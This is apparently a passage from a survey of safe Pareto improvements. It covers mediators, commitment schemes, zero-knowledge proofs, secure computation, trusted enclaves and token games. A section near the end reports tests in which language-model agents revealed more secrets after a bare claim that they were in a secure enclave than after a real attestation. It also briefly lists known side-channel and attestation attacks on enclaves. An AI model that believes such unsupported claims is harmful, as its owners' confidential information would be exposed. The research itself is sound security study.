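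Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on disputes between 1937 and 1985, and found that mediators without information of their own had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This fits their theorem but is weak evidence against Hörner and colleagues, since countries may turn to mediators in the disputes that are hardest to settle. Neither the theorem nor this finding covers mediators who have information of their own. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared intelligence and the results of war games with both governments to persuade them that neither would benefit from war.

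### Whether countries arm more

So far, the share of strong countries has been fixed. But if peace talks make it safer to be strong, more countries may arm. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2017) adds an earlier stage to the model, in which each country secretly decides whether to buy weapons that would make it strong. Because nobody else sees this choice, the weapons can't deter anyone.

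Without talks, a strong country demands 0.7 and a weak one accepts what is left, so war breaks out only when both are strong. Suppose a country can become strong by arming, at a cost of 0.125. In the example, the benefit of arming is 0.2 minus 0.15 times the chance that an armed country goes to war. The benefit equals the cost when an armed country fights half the time. Since it fights only armed opponents, half of all countries arm, and a quarter of disputes end in war.

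Now suppose that direct talks settle a tenth of the disputes between two armed countries. At first this makes war less likely. But war is the only penalty for arming, and the drawbacks of arming still balance its benefits only if an armed country fights half the time. The share of armed countries therefore rises to about 56%, because 90% of that share is one half.

| | War if half of all countries are armed | Countries that choose to arm | War after they choose |
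|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Direct talks that settle a tenth of clashes | 22.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Best mediator | 12.5% | 44% | 16% |

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that when the cost of arming is neither too low nor too high and γ is at least 1, any direct talks that make existing disputes more peaceful lead to more arming and more war overall. The mediator avoids this problem by reducing the gain from becoming strong. Strong countries get no more than they would by fighting, while weak ones sometimes get an equal split with a strong opponent.

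The mediator discourages arming even though it aims only to settle the current dispute. Meirowitz and colleagues show that even an institution designed to discourage arming could do no better, unless it had outside information or money to hand out. The result also holds if countries might strike a deal after the mediator quits, provided the chance of this is small enough.

### The laboratory test

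Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory on 144 people, mostly students, at Columbia University. In each round, the computer paired participants at random and privately made each one strong or weak. The pairs bargained over 100 points. If they failed to agree, the total shrank to 70 and, as in the example, a strong participant facing a weak one took all of it. Participants had an even chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-third chance in the others, where the best mediator doesn't need to blur any information.

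Each participant played 20 rounds of direct talks, in which partners exchanged messages and then made demands. In another 20 rounds, participants reported to a computer that followed the best mediator's rule, which stayed on screen throughout.

| | Weak participants who admitted weakness | Peace observed | Peace predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half strong, direct talks | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Half strong, mediator | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
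| One third strong, direct talks | 30% | 49% | 44% |
| One third strong, mediator | 64% | 46% | 78% |

The predictions for direct talks come from equilibria that Casella and colleagues identified for the laboratory game. They are lower than the theoretical best because the participants had no shared lottery to decide when talks would fail. Confidentiality roughly doubled honesty among weak participants, as the theory predicts, but it didn't produce more peace. In further rounds, a third participant acted as mediator without a published rule. This led to less honesty than the computer mediator did, and to even less peace.

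Part of the explanation is that the same rule has many equilibria, and the prediction refers to the most peaceful one. That equilibrium is also fragile when the mediator blurs the information it passes on. If everyone is honest, a strong participant who hears "equal split" is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak participant in ten bluffs, that strong participant is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent, and fighting becomes worth about 50.3 points instead of 50. A perfectly calculating strong participant would then reject every equal split. If all strong participants did so, peace would fall from 87.5% to about 56%, even if everyone were honest.

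In the experiment, honest strong participants rejected more than a third of the equal splits. The computer also quit more often because weak participants bluffed. These mistakes reduced the participants' own payoffs only slightly. When participants were equally likely to be strong or weak, 93% lost less than 5% of their best possible payoff through their choices when strong, and 64% did when weak. Participants therefore had little individual incentive to correct behaviour that caused many conflicts.

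A mediator that doesn't use blurring might be more reliable. With the same numbers, its best rule produces peace 80% of the time in theory, the same as the best direct talks, and strong participants could keep accepting equal splits despite a little lying. Casella and colleagues suggest redesigning the rule so that honest and obedient participants do strictly better than others. Until somebody tests such a rule, the evidence that confidentiality encourages honesty is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents conflict.

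### Fewer wars, but not an SPI

None of these mediators provides an SPI in the strict sense. An SPI is defined by comparing each default outcome with the outcome that replaces it, but the comparison in these models is between the average results of two equilibria.

Compared with no talks, the mediator leaves neither type of country worse off in expectation, but a strong country does worse when it faces a weak one. Its average payoff in that case falls from 0.7 to 0.625. It makes up this loss against other strong countries, so its overall expected payoff stays at 0.525, while a weak country's rises from 0.4 to 0.4375. Compared with the best direct talks, which gave strong countries 0.54, the mediator leaves them worse off even on average.

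If the mediator instead left every peaceful outcome alone and replaced only the wars, it could settle at most a fifth of the clashes between strong countries, because weak countries would start claiming strength if it settled more. Direct talks have the same limit. Everything the mediator achieves beyond that limit comes from giving strong countries less when they meet weak ones. If the mediator could check that weak countries were making the same demands they would have made without it (participation independence), it could settle every clash.

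Renegotiation therefore conflicts with this kind of mediation, because some conflicts have to happen to keep the reports honest.

The mediator also needs to know the probability that a country is strong, whereas an SPI is meant to work without such probabilities. The mediator's rule in the example is right only if half of all countries are strong. If 45% were strong, and the countries knew it, a strong country that heard "equal split" would expect about 0.517 from fighting and would reject the recommendation.

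### Bluffing, threats and leaks

A weak country that claims to be strong is bluffing about what it would do if the talks failed. Partial disclosure makes this bluff less attractive, and the same mechanism reduces the advantage of actually being strong. Such a mediator therefore doesn't help threateners the way Nash's umpire does.

However, the mediator hides only the countries' strength. The countries in these models have no commitment devices. If one of them could visibly bind itself to reject anything below 0.7, the mediator's confidentiality would not weaken that threat.

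The parties must also believe that the mediator keeps secrets. If the mediator told a strong country that its opponent had admitted weakness, the strong country would reject an equal split and fight, leaving the weak one with nothing. If a weak country sees a 10% chance of such a leak, its expected payoff from honesty falls from 0.4375 to about 0.428, while bluffing still yields 0.4375. Because the best mediator leaves weak countries exactly indifferent between honesty and bluffing, even a slight suspicion of a leak would make them lie.

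## Replacing the mediator with cryptography or secure hardware

The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe once used a mediator to find out how much a publisher valued one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price. If the publisher offered at least that much, it would get the poem for the secret price. A publisher who doesn't know the price does best to offer everything the poem is worth to it. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that and no more. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell the story to show why parties might want to do without a mediator. Four tools can take over parts of a mediator's job:

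| Tool | What it hides | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment scheme | A message, until the sender opens it | The sender hasn't changed the message since committing to it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything about some hidden data except one statement | The statement is true of the hidden data |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's input, apart from what the result implies | The result follows from the inputs |
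| Trusted execution environment | Whatever a program handles inside a protected part of a chip | Which program produced the result |

### Sealing a message

A commitment scheme is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Canetti and colleagues describe one for a single bit (0 or 1). Everybody knows a large prime number q and two other numbers, g and h. To commit to 0, the sender picks a secret random exponent ρ and sends the remainder when g^ρ is divided by q. To commit to 1, the sender uses h instead of g. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the bit and the exponent, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the result matches. The sender can commit to a longer message one bit at a time.

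Suppose q is 23, g is 2 and h is 3. A sender who commits to 0 with the exponent 5 sends 9, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves 9 after division by 23. Committing to 1 with the exponent 2 also gives 9, because 3² is 9, so the receiver can't tell which bit was chosen and the scheme is hiding. But with numbers this small, the sender could find the other exponent and claim afterwards to have committed to 1. If q has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the other exponent, which makes the scheme binding. A sender who found it could also work out which power of g equals h. Finding that power is the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects much internet traffic. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve it, but there are commitment schemes based on other problems.

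The drivers in Chicken could use such a scheme to flip a coin over the telephone:

1. A picks 0 or 1 at random and sends a commitment to it.
2. B picks 0 or 1 at random and announces it.
3. A opens its commitment.
4. If the bits match, A dares and B swerves. If they differ, B dares and A swerves.

B can't read A's bit and so can't react to it, and A can't change its bit after hearing B's. If both parties commit before either opens its commitment, the same method lets them submit demands or programs simultaneously without trusting anyone to collect them.

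This kind of commitment binds a party to a message, not to an action. Alice could send Bob a commitment to the words "I will advertise against you if you stay" and open it the next day. That would prove she had written the threat in advance, but it wouldn't make her spend the $100. Canetti and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings of "commitment". In their designs, cryptography exposes a party that breaks its own rule, but somebody still has to punish that party. A commitment scheme alone is therefore not enough to achieve an SPI or make a threat credible.

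### Proving something about a secret

Goethe could have committed to the price himself. If the publisher's offer was high enough, he would open the commitment and sell. If it was too low, he would have to prove this without revealing the price, or the publisher might suspect him of changing his mind.

Suppose the price is 11 and the publisher offers 5. In binary, 11 is 1011, and Goethe has committed to each of the four bits. A four-bit number is greater than 5 if its first bit is 1, or if its second and third bits are both 1. So Goethe has to prove that at least one of the first and second bits is 1, and that at least one of the first and third bits is 1.

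He can prove each of these without showing which bit is 1, using a zero-knowledge proof. Roughly, the publisher sends a random number, and Goethe splits it into two challenges, one for each bit. He can choose one challenge in advance and fake its answer. The publisher's number then determines the other challenge, which he can answer only if he can open that bit as a 1. The publisher can't tell which answer is fake, so it learns only that the price is above 5.

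Canetti and colleagues prove that the method works for any rule that maps the parties' reports to an outcome. Without ever revealing the rule, someone can commit to it, prove that it has some property, such as giving everyone a reason to be honest, and later prove that the announced outcome followed from it. The guarantees hold against anyone without enormous computing power, except for a tiny chance of error. The simplest examples need so little computation that a smartwatch could run them.

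An earlier version of the paper also covered players who commit to hidden strategies and prove only certain properties of them, which is close to what an SPI needs. Party B could commit to a renegotiation program and prove that it uses the same default against participants and non-participants, without revealing what it demands. That would establish participation independence for the program, but B would still need to show that it will run this program. No such proof can establish foreknowledge independence, which even readable source code doesn't show. A threatener can use the same tool to prove that its program will do harm after a refusal, while hiding everything else about the program.

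Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, point out two further limits. The recipient of a proof has to know what to ask the other side to prove. A buyer looking for a forklift might accept a proof that the seller's secret product can lift 10,000 pounds when the product is actually an elephant. The proven statement can also be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, proof that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes even without technical details.

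A zero-knowledge proof also cannot show that the underlying data is accurate. For example, a country can prove that the number it has committed to is above 0.6, but not that this number is its real chance of winning a war.

### Computing without a mediator

In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly calculate a result from their private inputs. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) defines the goal as revealing nothing about the inputs except what anyone could deduce from the result.

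Suppose three allies want to know how much they can spend together, but each wants to keep its budget secret. The budgets are 20, 35 and 10. Each ally splits its budget into three random-looking shares whose sum, ignoring the hundreds, equals the budget. It keeps one share and gives one to each of the others.

| | Share for X | Share for Y | Share for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's budget, 20 | 71 | 64 | 85 |
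| Y's budget, 35 | 12 | 90 | 33 |
| Z's budget, 10 | 48 | 5 | 57 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 31 | 59 | 75 |

Each ally announces the sum of the shares it holds. These sums add up to 165, so the total budget is 65. No ally has seen enough shares to work out another's budget. But if X and Y tell each other their budgets, they can subtract both from 65 to find Z's. No protocol can prevent this, since Z's budget follows from the total and the other two budgets. Similar methods exist for multiplication, and a computer can build any calculation out of additions and multiplications.

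Such a protocol can replace a mediator that recommends actions. In Chicken, a mediator could randomly pick one of the three outcomes without a crash and tell each driver only its own action. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to dare or to swerve, so it expects 2 from swerving and −2 from daring, and it obeys. If it knew that the other had also been told to swerve, it would dare. As *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) explains, a protocol that replaces this mediator must draw the actions with the right probabilities and show each player only its own. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in 2000 that two players can do this with cryptography, as long as each is ready to punish the other for quitting halfway.

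Abraham and colleagues worked out in 2006 how many players it takes to replace a mediator in general, and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) shows when this is impossible. Let n be the number of players, k the number who might deviate together because they benefit, and t the number who might do anything, for instance out of malice.

- If n > 3k + 3t, the players can replace the mediator by talking to each other, without knowing each other's payoffs.
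- If n > 2k + 3t, they can do so if they know the payoffs of the self-interested players and have a suitable way to punish deviation.
- If n > k + 3t, they can come as close as they like to the mediator's results by using cryptography.
- If n is any smaller, even cryptography isn't enough in general.

This gives the following minimum numbers of players:

| | One selfish deviator | Two who collude | One malicious player |
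|---|---|---|---|
| Talking only | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Talking, with known payoffs and punishment | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Most disputes in the SPI literature have two sides, so they fall in the bottom row. Two selfish parties can replace a mediator only approximately, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) adds that the time this takes depends on their payoffs and on how close the approximation has to be. If either party might be malicious, there is no general method for replacing the mediator.

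Canetti and colleagues raise another problem with protocols that hide the parties' types. Each party sends a mediator only one report, but without a mediator the parties exchange many messages. Every message is a chance to make a threat, such as refusing to continue unless the other side changes its input.

### A secure renegotiation

No published protocol appears to apply these tools to renegotiation programs, so the following example is constructed. It uses the scheduling game, where each assistant gets 3 for meeting in its favourite slot (slot 1 for A, slot 2 for B), 1 for meeting in either of the other two, and 0 if they don't meet.

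Suppose each assistant's default is to insist on its favourite slot for a secret number of rounds, between 1 and 10, and then give way. If A's number is higher, they meet in slot 1. If B's is higher, they meet in slot 2. If the numbers are equal, they don't meet. Both have agreed to replace a failed meeting with slot 3. They then proceed as follows:

1. Each assistant publishes a commitment to its number and binds itself to use that number if the renegotiation doesn't take place.
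2. Each enters its number in a secure computation, along with the exponents that open its commitment.
3. The computation checks the numbers against the commitments. If either doesn't match, the computation stops and both assistants play their defaults.
4. The computation works out the default outcome and replaces it with slot 3 if the numbers are equal.
5. It tells both assistants which slot to pick, and nothing else.

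A can still learn something about B's number from the result. If A's number is 7, slot 1 means that B's number is below 7, slot 2 means that it is above 7, and slot 3 means that it is exactly 7. An ordinary renegotiation program would have read B's number in every case. Even bargaining without an SPI would have revealed it whenever B gave way first, because A would have seen the round in which B did so. But if the two negotiate regularly and B always uses the same number, A can find it within four meetings by varying its own.

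The hard part is making sure that the assistants enter their numbers honestly. With slot 3 as the fallback, an assistant that is sure the other will take part loses nothing by entering 10, because it gets 3 if the other's number is lower and 1 if it isn't. Suppose A would have held out for 7 rounds and B for 4. By default they would have met in slot 1, which is worth 3 to A. If both enter 10, they meet in slot 3 and A gets only 1, so the arrangement is no longer an SPI.

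Each side therefore needs to know several things about the other's input:

- The number is the one that the other side committed to. Step 3 checks this.
- The other side would use the same number against a non-participant. The promise in step 1 covers this if something enforces it.
- The other side didn't choose a higher number because it expected to renegotiate. Cryptography can't show this.
- If the input describes something physical, such as the strength of an army, the description is true. This takes inspectors or trustworthy sensors.

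The parties must also act on the result. In the scheduling game they have an incentive to do so, because an assistant that picks any other slot gets 0. In the desert example, a country told to make an unarmed demand would do better by sending its army, so the secure computation would have to control the commissions' actions or be backed by some other commitment device.

The secrecy also doesn't rule out extortion, because A can reveal its demand whenever it wants. If A commits to 10 and opens its commitment before B has chosen a number, B can see that A won't give way. If B would have yielded to this by default, it enters a lower number, and A gets slot 1.

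### Quitting early

When the drivers flip their coin, A knows the result as soon as B announces its bit, and A can refuse to open its commitment if it doesn't like the result. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol completely solves this problem. One party can always bias the coin by quitting at the right moment, and adding rounds to the protocol reduces the possible bias only slowly. Two parties therefore can't, in general, guarantee that a secure computation gives its result to both of them or to neither. They can for some simple functions, including certain comparisons of two numbers.

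In the secure renegotiation, suppose both numbers are 7. A receives the result "slot 3" and quits before B receives it. A now knows that B will hold out for exactly 7 rounds. If A can still change its default, it holds out for 8 and gets 3 instead of 1. But if A is bound to its number, both assistants hold out for 7 rounds and A gets 0, so it has no reason to quit. Falling back on the default thus protects an SPI against early quitting, provided that the default is binding. It doesn't keep B's number secret, since A has learned it either way.

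Cryptographers have developed three main remedies for cases where the fallback isn't enough:

- Each party pays a deposit, which it loses if it quits. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 2 to A. Somebody, or a program on a blockchain, has to hold the deposits and decide who quit, and a party whose connection fails may lose its money too. For a state that is about to lose a territory, no realistic deposit may be large enough.
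- The parties release the result gradually, so that neither is ever far ahead. If one quits, the other can work out the rest with a similar amount of computation. This takes many rounds and favours the side with more computing power. It also works badly when the result is a simple yes or no.
- A third party steps in only if there is a dispute. Each side first gives the other an encrypted copy of what it owes, which the third party can unlock, and proves that the copy is genuine. If everyone behaves, the third party never sees anything. But it has to be available when needed, and it could collude with one side, as Goethe's lawyer did.

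### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip, often called an enclave. It is meant to keep data secret even from whoever owns and runs the computer. Through a process called remote attestation, people elsewhere can check which program is running inside it:

1. The parties agree on a program and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
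2. The chip loads the program into the enclave, calculates the hash itself, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. Each party checks the signature and the hash. Only then does it send its secrets, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to AI models. The chip signs hashes of the model, its inputs and its output. The owner of a private input publishes a commitment to it, so that others can check, without seeing the input, that the model used it. In the secure renegotiation, this would serve as step 3, but it wouldn't show whether the committed number was inflated.

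An enclave is much faster than a multi-party computation, and it can run large AI models. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which the secure mode of NVIDIA's Hopper chips reduced performance by no more than 7%. An enclave is therefore currently the most practical way to build the sealed box that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed. It can also send its result to all parties at once, although whoever runs the computer may be able to block one of the messages.

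In return, the parties have to trust the chip and its maker. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recovered secrets from the timing of operations or from patterns of memory use. Other published attacks have undermined attestation, allowing an attacker to pass off an insecure machine as a secure one. Chip makers have fixed some weaknesses with updates, but they generally say their products aren't designed to withstand attacks that need physical access to the machine. Designs built on these chips often exclude such attacks too. *zk-Agreements* (2025), for example, explicitly leaves physical tampering out of its threat model. Two hostile states could hardly do the same, because whichever of them hosted the computer would have physical access to it.

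### Showing an invention without giving it away

Stephenson and colleagues study a use for enclaves that resembles conditional disclosure. An inventor needs an investor, but keeps the idea secret because the investor won't pay before seeing it and won't need to pay afterward. In an NDAI agreement (a non-disclosure agreement carried out by AI agents), each side sends an agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes everything.

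Suppose the idea is worth 80 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Stephenson and colleagues assume the agents split the gain of 40 equally, so the investor pays 60 and keeps 20. Without the enclave, the inventor would have had 40 and the investor nothing. They prove that if the agents are competent and the enclave is secure enough, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a deal, which leaves both sides better off. This outcome improves on one predictable default, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents have to accept a particular rule for dividing the gain.

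How much the enclave can protect depends on what a thief would gain. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability p of being noticed and the penalty is C, they calculate that the secret is safe up to a value of

kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 20%, a single provider can protect a secret worth a quarter of the penalty, while three can protect one worth about 2.9 times the penalty. This assumes that the colluders pay if anyone notices any breach. An intermediate step in the paper instead assumes that they pay only if every breach is noticed, in which case three providers could protect a secret worth just 2% of the penalty. The difference matters for military secrets, which may be worth more than any penalty a provider could pay.

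An enclave can also make hard bargaining more effective. The investor gives its agent a budget to protect itself against the agent's mistakes. But if the budget is 45, the inventor's agent can't get 60, and it accepts 45 because that is still better than 40. This is risky for the investor, because if the idea turns out to be worth 100 with help and 50 without, there will be no deal. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the inventor's agent could respond by handing over only part of the idea, or that the rules could require the investor to reveal the budget inside the enclave. Otherwise, the inventor might set a fixed minimum price of its own. If that minimum were 60 and the budget 45, there would be no deal, just as when both sides demand 60%.

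Deletion, however, can weaken some threats. Schlegel and Sun study agents that can commit to forgetting what they have learned. A negotiator sometimes refuses a reasonable offer in order to appear tough in later rounds. If the other side is certain to forget the offer and the refusal, refusing no longer builds a reputation. This helps only with threats that depend on memories inside the enclave, because everyone can still see a threat carried out in the outside world.

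### Language models in the enclave

A language model inside an enclave could also act as the mediator. Each party would send it an encrypted account of what it could accept. The model would look for a compromise, and the enclave would release either the proposed terms or "no deal" and delete the rest. A language model can handle conditions in ordinary language and suggest terms that neither side had thought of, whereas a multi-party computation requires the parties to agree on an exact formula in advance.

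Attestation proves only which model ran, and that model may be biased. The parties still have a reason to exaggerate, too. The mediators in the previous section relied on rules that make honesty each party's best strategy, and it would be very hard to prove that a language model follows such a rule. Since both parties have to approve the model beforehand, each might also practise on a copy to find the wording that wins the best terms.

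AI agents that bargain in an enclave must also recognise when it is safe to disclose information. A language model can't detect what machine it is running on, so it has to rely on its input. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about ten inventions, over 2,000 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the ten models, scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

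| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. A successful attestation had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. On average, an unsupported claim increased disclosure far more than the proof did, whereas security requires the opposite. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in a simulated enclave formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that negotiated normally.

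Bottazzi and Park didn't use real enclaves, and they assume that a model discloses more because it judges disclosure to be safer, which may not always be true. The problem may also be easier to solve than their results suggest, because an agent's owner could check the attestation before sending the agent in, then instruct it to disclose. The model then wouldn't have to judge the evidence itself.

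## Safe Pareto improvements that need only after-the-fact checks

In the desert example, the commissions have to treat an unarmed standoff as if it were a war. Somebody has to check that they do, and watching the desert isn't enough. The check requires seeing how the decision is made, which is possible with a program's code but not with a cabinet. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) argues that this kind of transparency seems out of reach when the people with a stake in the decisions make them themselves.

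They look instead for SPIs that rest on ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises whose breach others can detect from how the parties played the game. For example, others can check whether a party kept a promise to leave its army at home, but not a promise to dislike standoffs. Outside enforcement more or less requires such promises, since a court can't punish a breach it can't see. The parties also don't need representatives, because they can play the changed game themselves.

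### Giving up actions

The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each can demand a little, a medium amount or a lot. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. Loopholes help Alice whatever Bob does, so by default she includes them and Bob insists on a simple contract. How much each will demand remains open.

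Now suppose Alice promises their friends that she won't use loopholes, and breaking the promise would cost her more than the loopholes are worth. Bob no longer needs a simple contract. The table shows the payoffs before and after her promise, with Alice's first:

| | Bob demands a little | Bob demands a medium amount | Bob demands a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands a little | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
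| Alice demands a medium amount | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| Alice demands a lot | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Both gain exactly 1 in every cell, so they have the same reasons as before to press or to yield. To check the promise, Bob only has to read the contract. In the published payoffs, however, Bob is indifferent between simple and flexible contracts once the loopholes are gone. If he still insisted on a simple one, Alice would do worse than by default, so the guarantee holds only if he at least slightly prefers a flexible one.

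Finding a disarmament that works can be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two differently drawn networks are the same. No known method is guaranteed to solve that problem in time that grows only moderately with its size, though computer scientists don't count it among the hardest problems either. Deciding whether any suitable disarmament exists is NP-complete, even when there are two parties and only one disarms. In the worst case, every known method requires something like a search through the possible sets of actions. A party with 10 actions has about 1,000 sets to consider, and one with 30 has about a billion. This matters little for Alice and Bob, but it could matter for AI agents with many options.

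### Playing for tokens

In a token game, two parties announce moves that have no effect by themselves. Each party writes a move on paper and both reveal their papers at the same time, or they use a cryptographic commitment for the same purpose. The parties have bound themselves beforehand to translate each pair of announcements into real actions, sometimes by drawing lots.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a neat example in their paper on extending SPIs. It is the game of Chicken with one more action for B, called "concede":

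| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never concede by choice, since swerving is better for B whatever A does. But conceding produces the largest total, 8, and the drivers can share it if they can commit to payments. They agree to announce "dare" or "swerve" and to turn each original payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

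| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| A "dare", B "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | A dares, B concedes, A pays B 3 |
| A "swerve", B "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | A dares, B concedes, A pays B 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | A dares, B concedes, A pays B 4 |

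Every new payoff is at least as high as the one it replaces. In the original game, a driver does better by daring if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is below 1/6. The same threshold applies to announcing "dare" in the new game, because the new rule halves every difference between payoffs. Each driver therefore announces the move it would have made in the original game, and both do at least as well as they would have done there.

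An ordinary deal couldn't do this for two drivers who each expect 5 by default, because no agreement can give them more than 8 in total. The token game doesn't change what either driver expects.

It also has to keep the clash unpleasant. Suppose the drivers want a rule that treats them alike and gives each of them more than −2 in a clash. They would have to shrink the differences between payoffs further, and since the total can't exceed 8, the winner's payoff would drop below 5. The driver who expected to win would then refuse. Some real crashes therefore remain in this version, and the −2 is only an average.

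Ordinary Chicken, without "concede" and without payments, has no SPI of this kind. Its three peaceful outcomes (5 and 1, 3 and 3, 1 and 5) are all Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither driver can gain unless the other loses. A valid rule must therefore leave these payoffs unchanged. But if a rule that multiplies payoffs and adds a constant leaves both 1 and 5 unchanged, it also leaves −9 unchanged. In general, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game has no such SPI if two different outcomes that might occur by default are already Pareto-optimal. Agreeing on a single outcome can't help in such a game either, because that outcome would have to be at least as good for each player as both of the default ones.

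Finding a token game is easier than finding a disarmament. If the parties may draw lots, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a token game exists. If each combination of announcements has to stand for one definite outcome, polynomial time is still enough for any fixed number of parties, but the work grows faster as more parties join. Drawing lots requires little extra trust, because the parties can toss a coin in public and anyone can later compare their actions with the result.

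### Acting on a revealed default

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's third kind of promise refers directly to the default. The parties reveal how they would have played and commit to replacing certain outcomes. In ordinary Chicken, they could agree to both swerve if their defaults would have led to a crash, and otherwise to play their defaults.

This is the most powerful of the three kinds. If everyone can reveal their default, an SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome could be replaced with one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. A computer can find one quickly. The parties also don't need to assume that people play similar games alike, because they apply the replacement to their defaults instead of playing a new game.

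In return for needing only after-the-fact checks, these improvements give up much of the privacy that the other two kinds preserve. Observers can check the promise only if the defaults are credibly on record, and most people's defaults exist only in their heads. Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer two exceptions: a party might be known to copy a public figure's strategy, or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. A program with readable code would be a third. Otherwise, a driver who announces "I would have dared" may be making it up, especially if a clash no longer does any harm.

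Sometimes only one party needs to reveal its default. In another example, player 1 has two tempting actions and two restrained ones, and player 2 prefers different replies depending on which sort it expects. By default, player 1 takes a tempting action, and the possible payoffs are 4 and 2, 2 and 4, or 1 each. Player 1 then promises to take the first restrained action if it would have taken the first tempting one, and the second restrained action if it would have taken the second. Player 2, who reveals nothing, now faces the same choice as before with each of its own payoffs 1 higher. The possible payoffs become 5 and 3, 3 and 5, and, in place of 1 each, either 3 and 2 or 2 each. But deciding whether such a one-sided promise exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game.

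### Burning money, payments and bets

The game with "concede" shows how much payments can add. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study them alongside two other ways of adjusting payoffs.

One option is to burn money, which means destroying something of value. This can help because a token game has to preserve each party's incentives exactly, and sometimes every way of making one party better off gives the other too much. In one example, a default outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 0. The players can improve on it by switching to an outcome worth 5 to each, but player 2's payoff has to stay at 0 to keep its incentives the same, so player 2 promises to burn all 5. Burning has limited use in two-player games, because if a plain token game can't create any SPI, adding burning can't create one that benefits both players.

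Payments between the players do more, since then only the total has to be achievable. Suppose one driver in ordinary Chicken gets 6 instead of 5 for winning:

| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

In the third row, for instance, the first driver really dares, gets 6, and pays the second 4. This requires no unused action like "concede". But the second driver never gains anything, and so has no reason to put effort into the arrangement, though also no reason to object to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that no other SPI with payments would give either driver more in any row.

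If both drivers get 5 for winning, payments alone don't help, because every peaceful outcome already has the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore bring in an outside bettor. Both drivers promise to swerve whatever they announce, and then to make payments that leave each with its original payoff. If both announce "dare", each must hand over 12, which reduces its payoff from 3 to −9. The drivers can't keep this money, since that would make a clash less bad for them and change their incentives, so before they play, they sell the bettor the right to receive it.

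The buyer gets 24 if both drivers announce "dare" and nothing otherwise. If it expects each driver to announce "dare" with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24/36, or 2/3, and each driver gains 1/3 for certain. This is insurance in reverse, because the drivers take a fixed sum first and pay out if both announce "dare". Such an SPI exists for almost any game in which the parties could clash, as long as somebody thinks a clash is possible and will pay something for the right.

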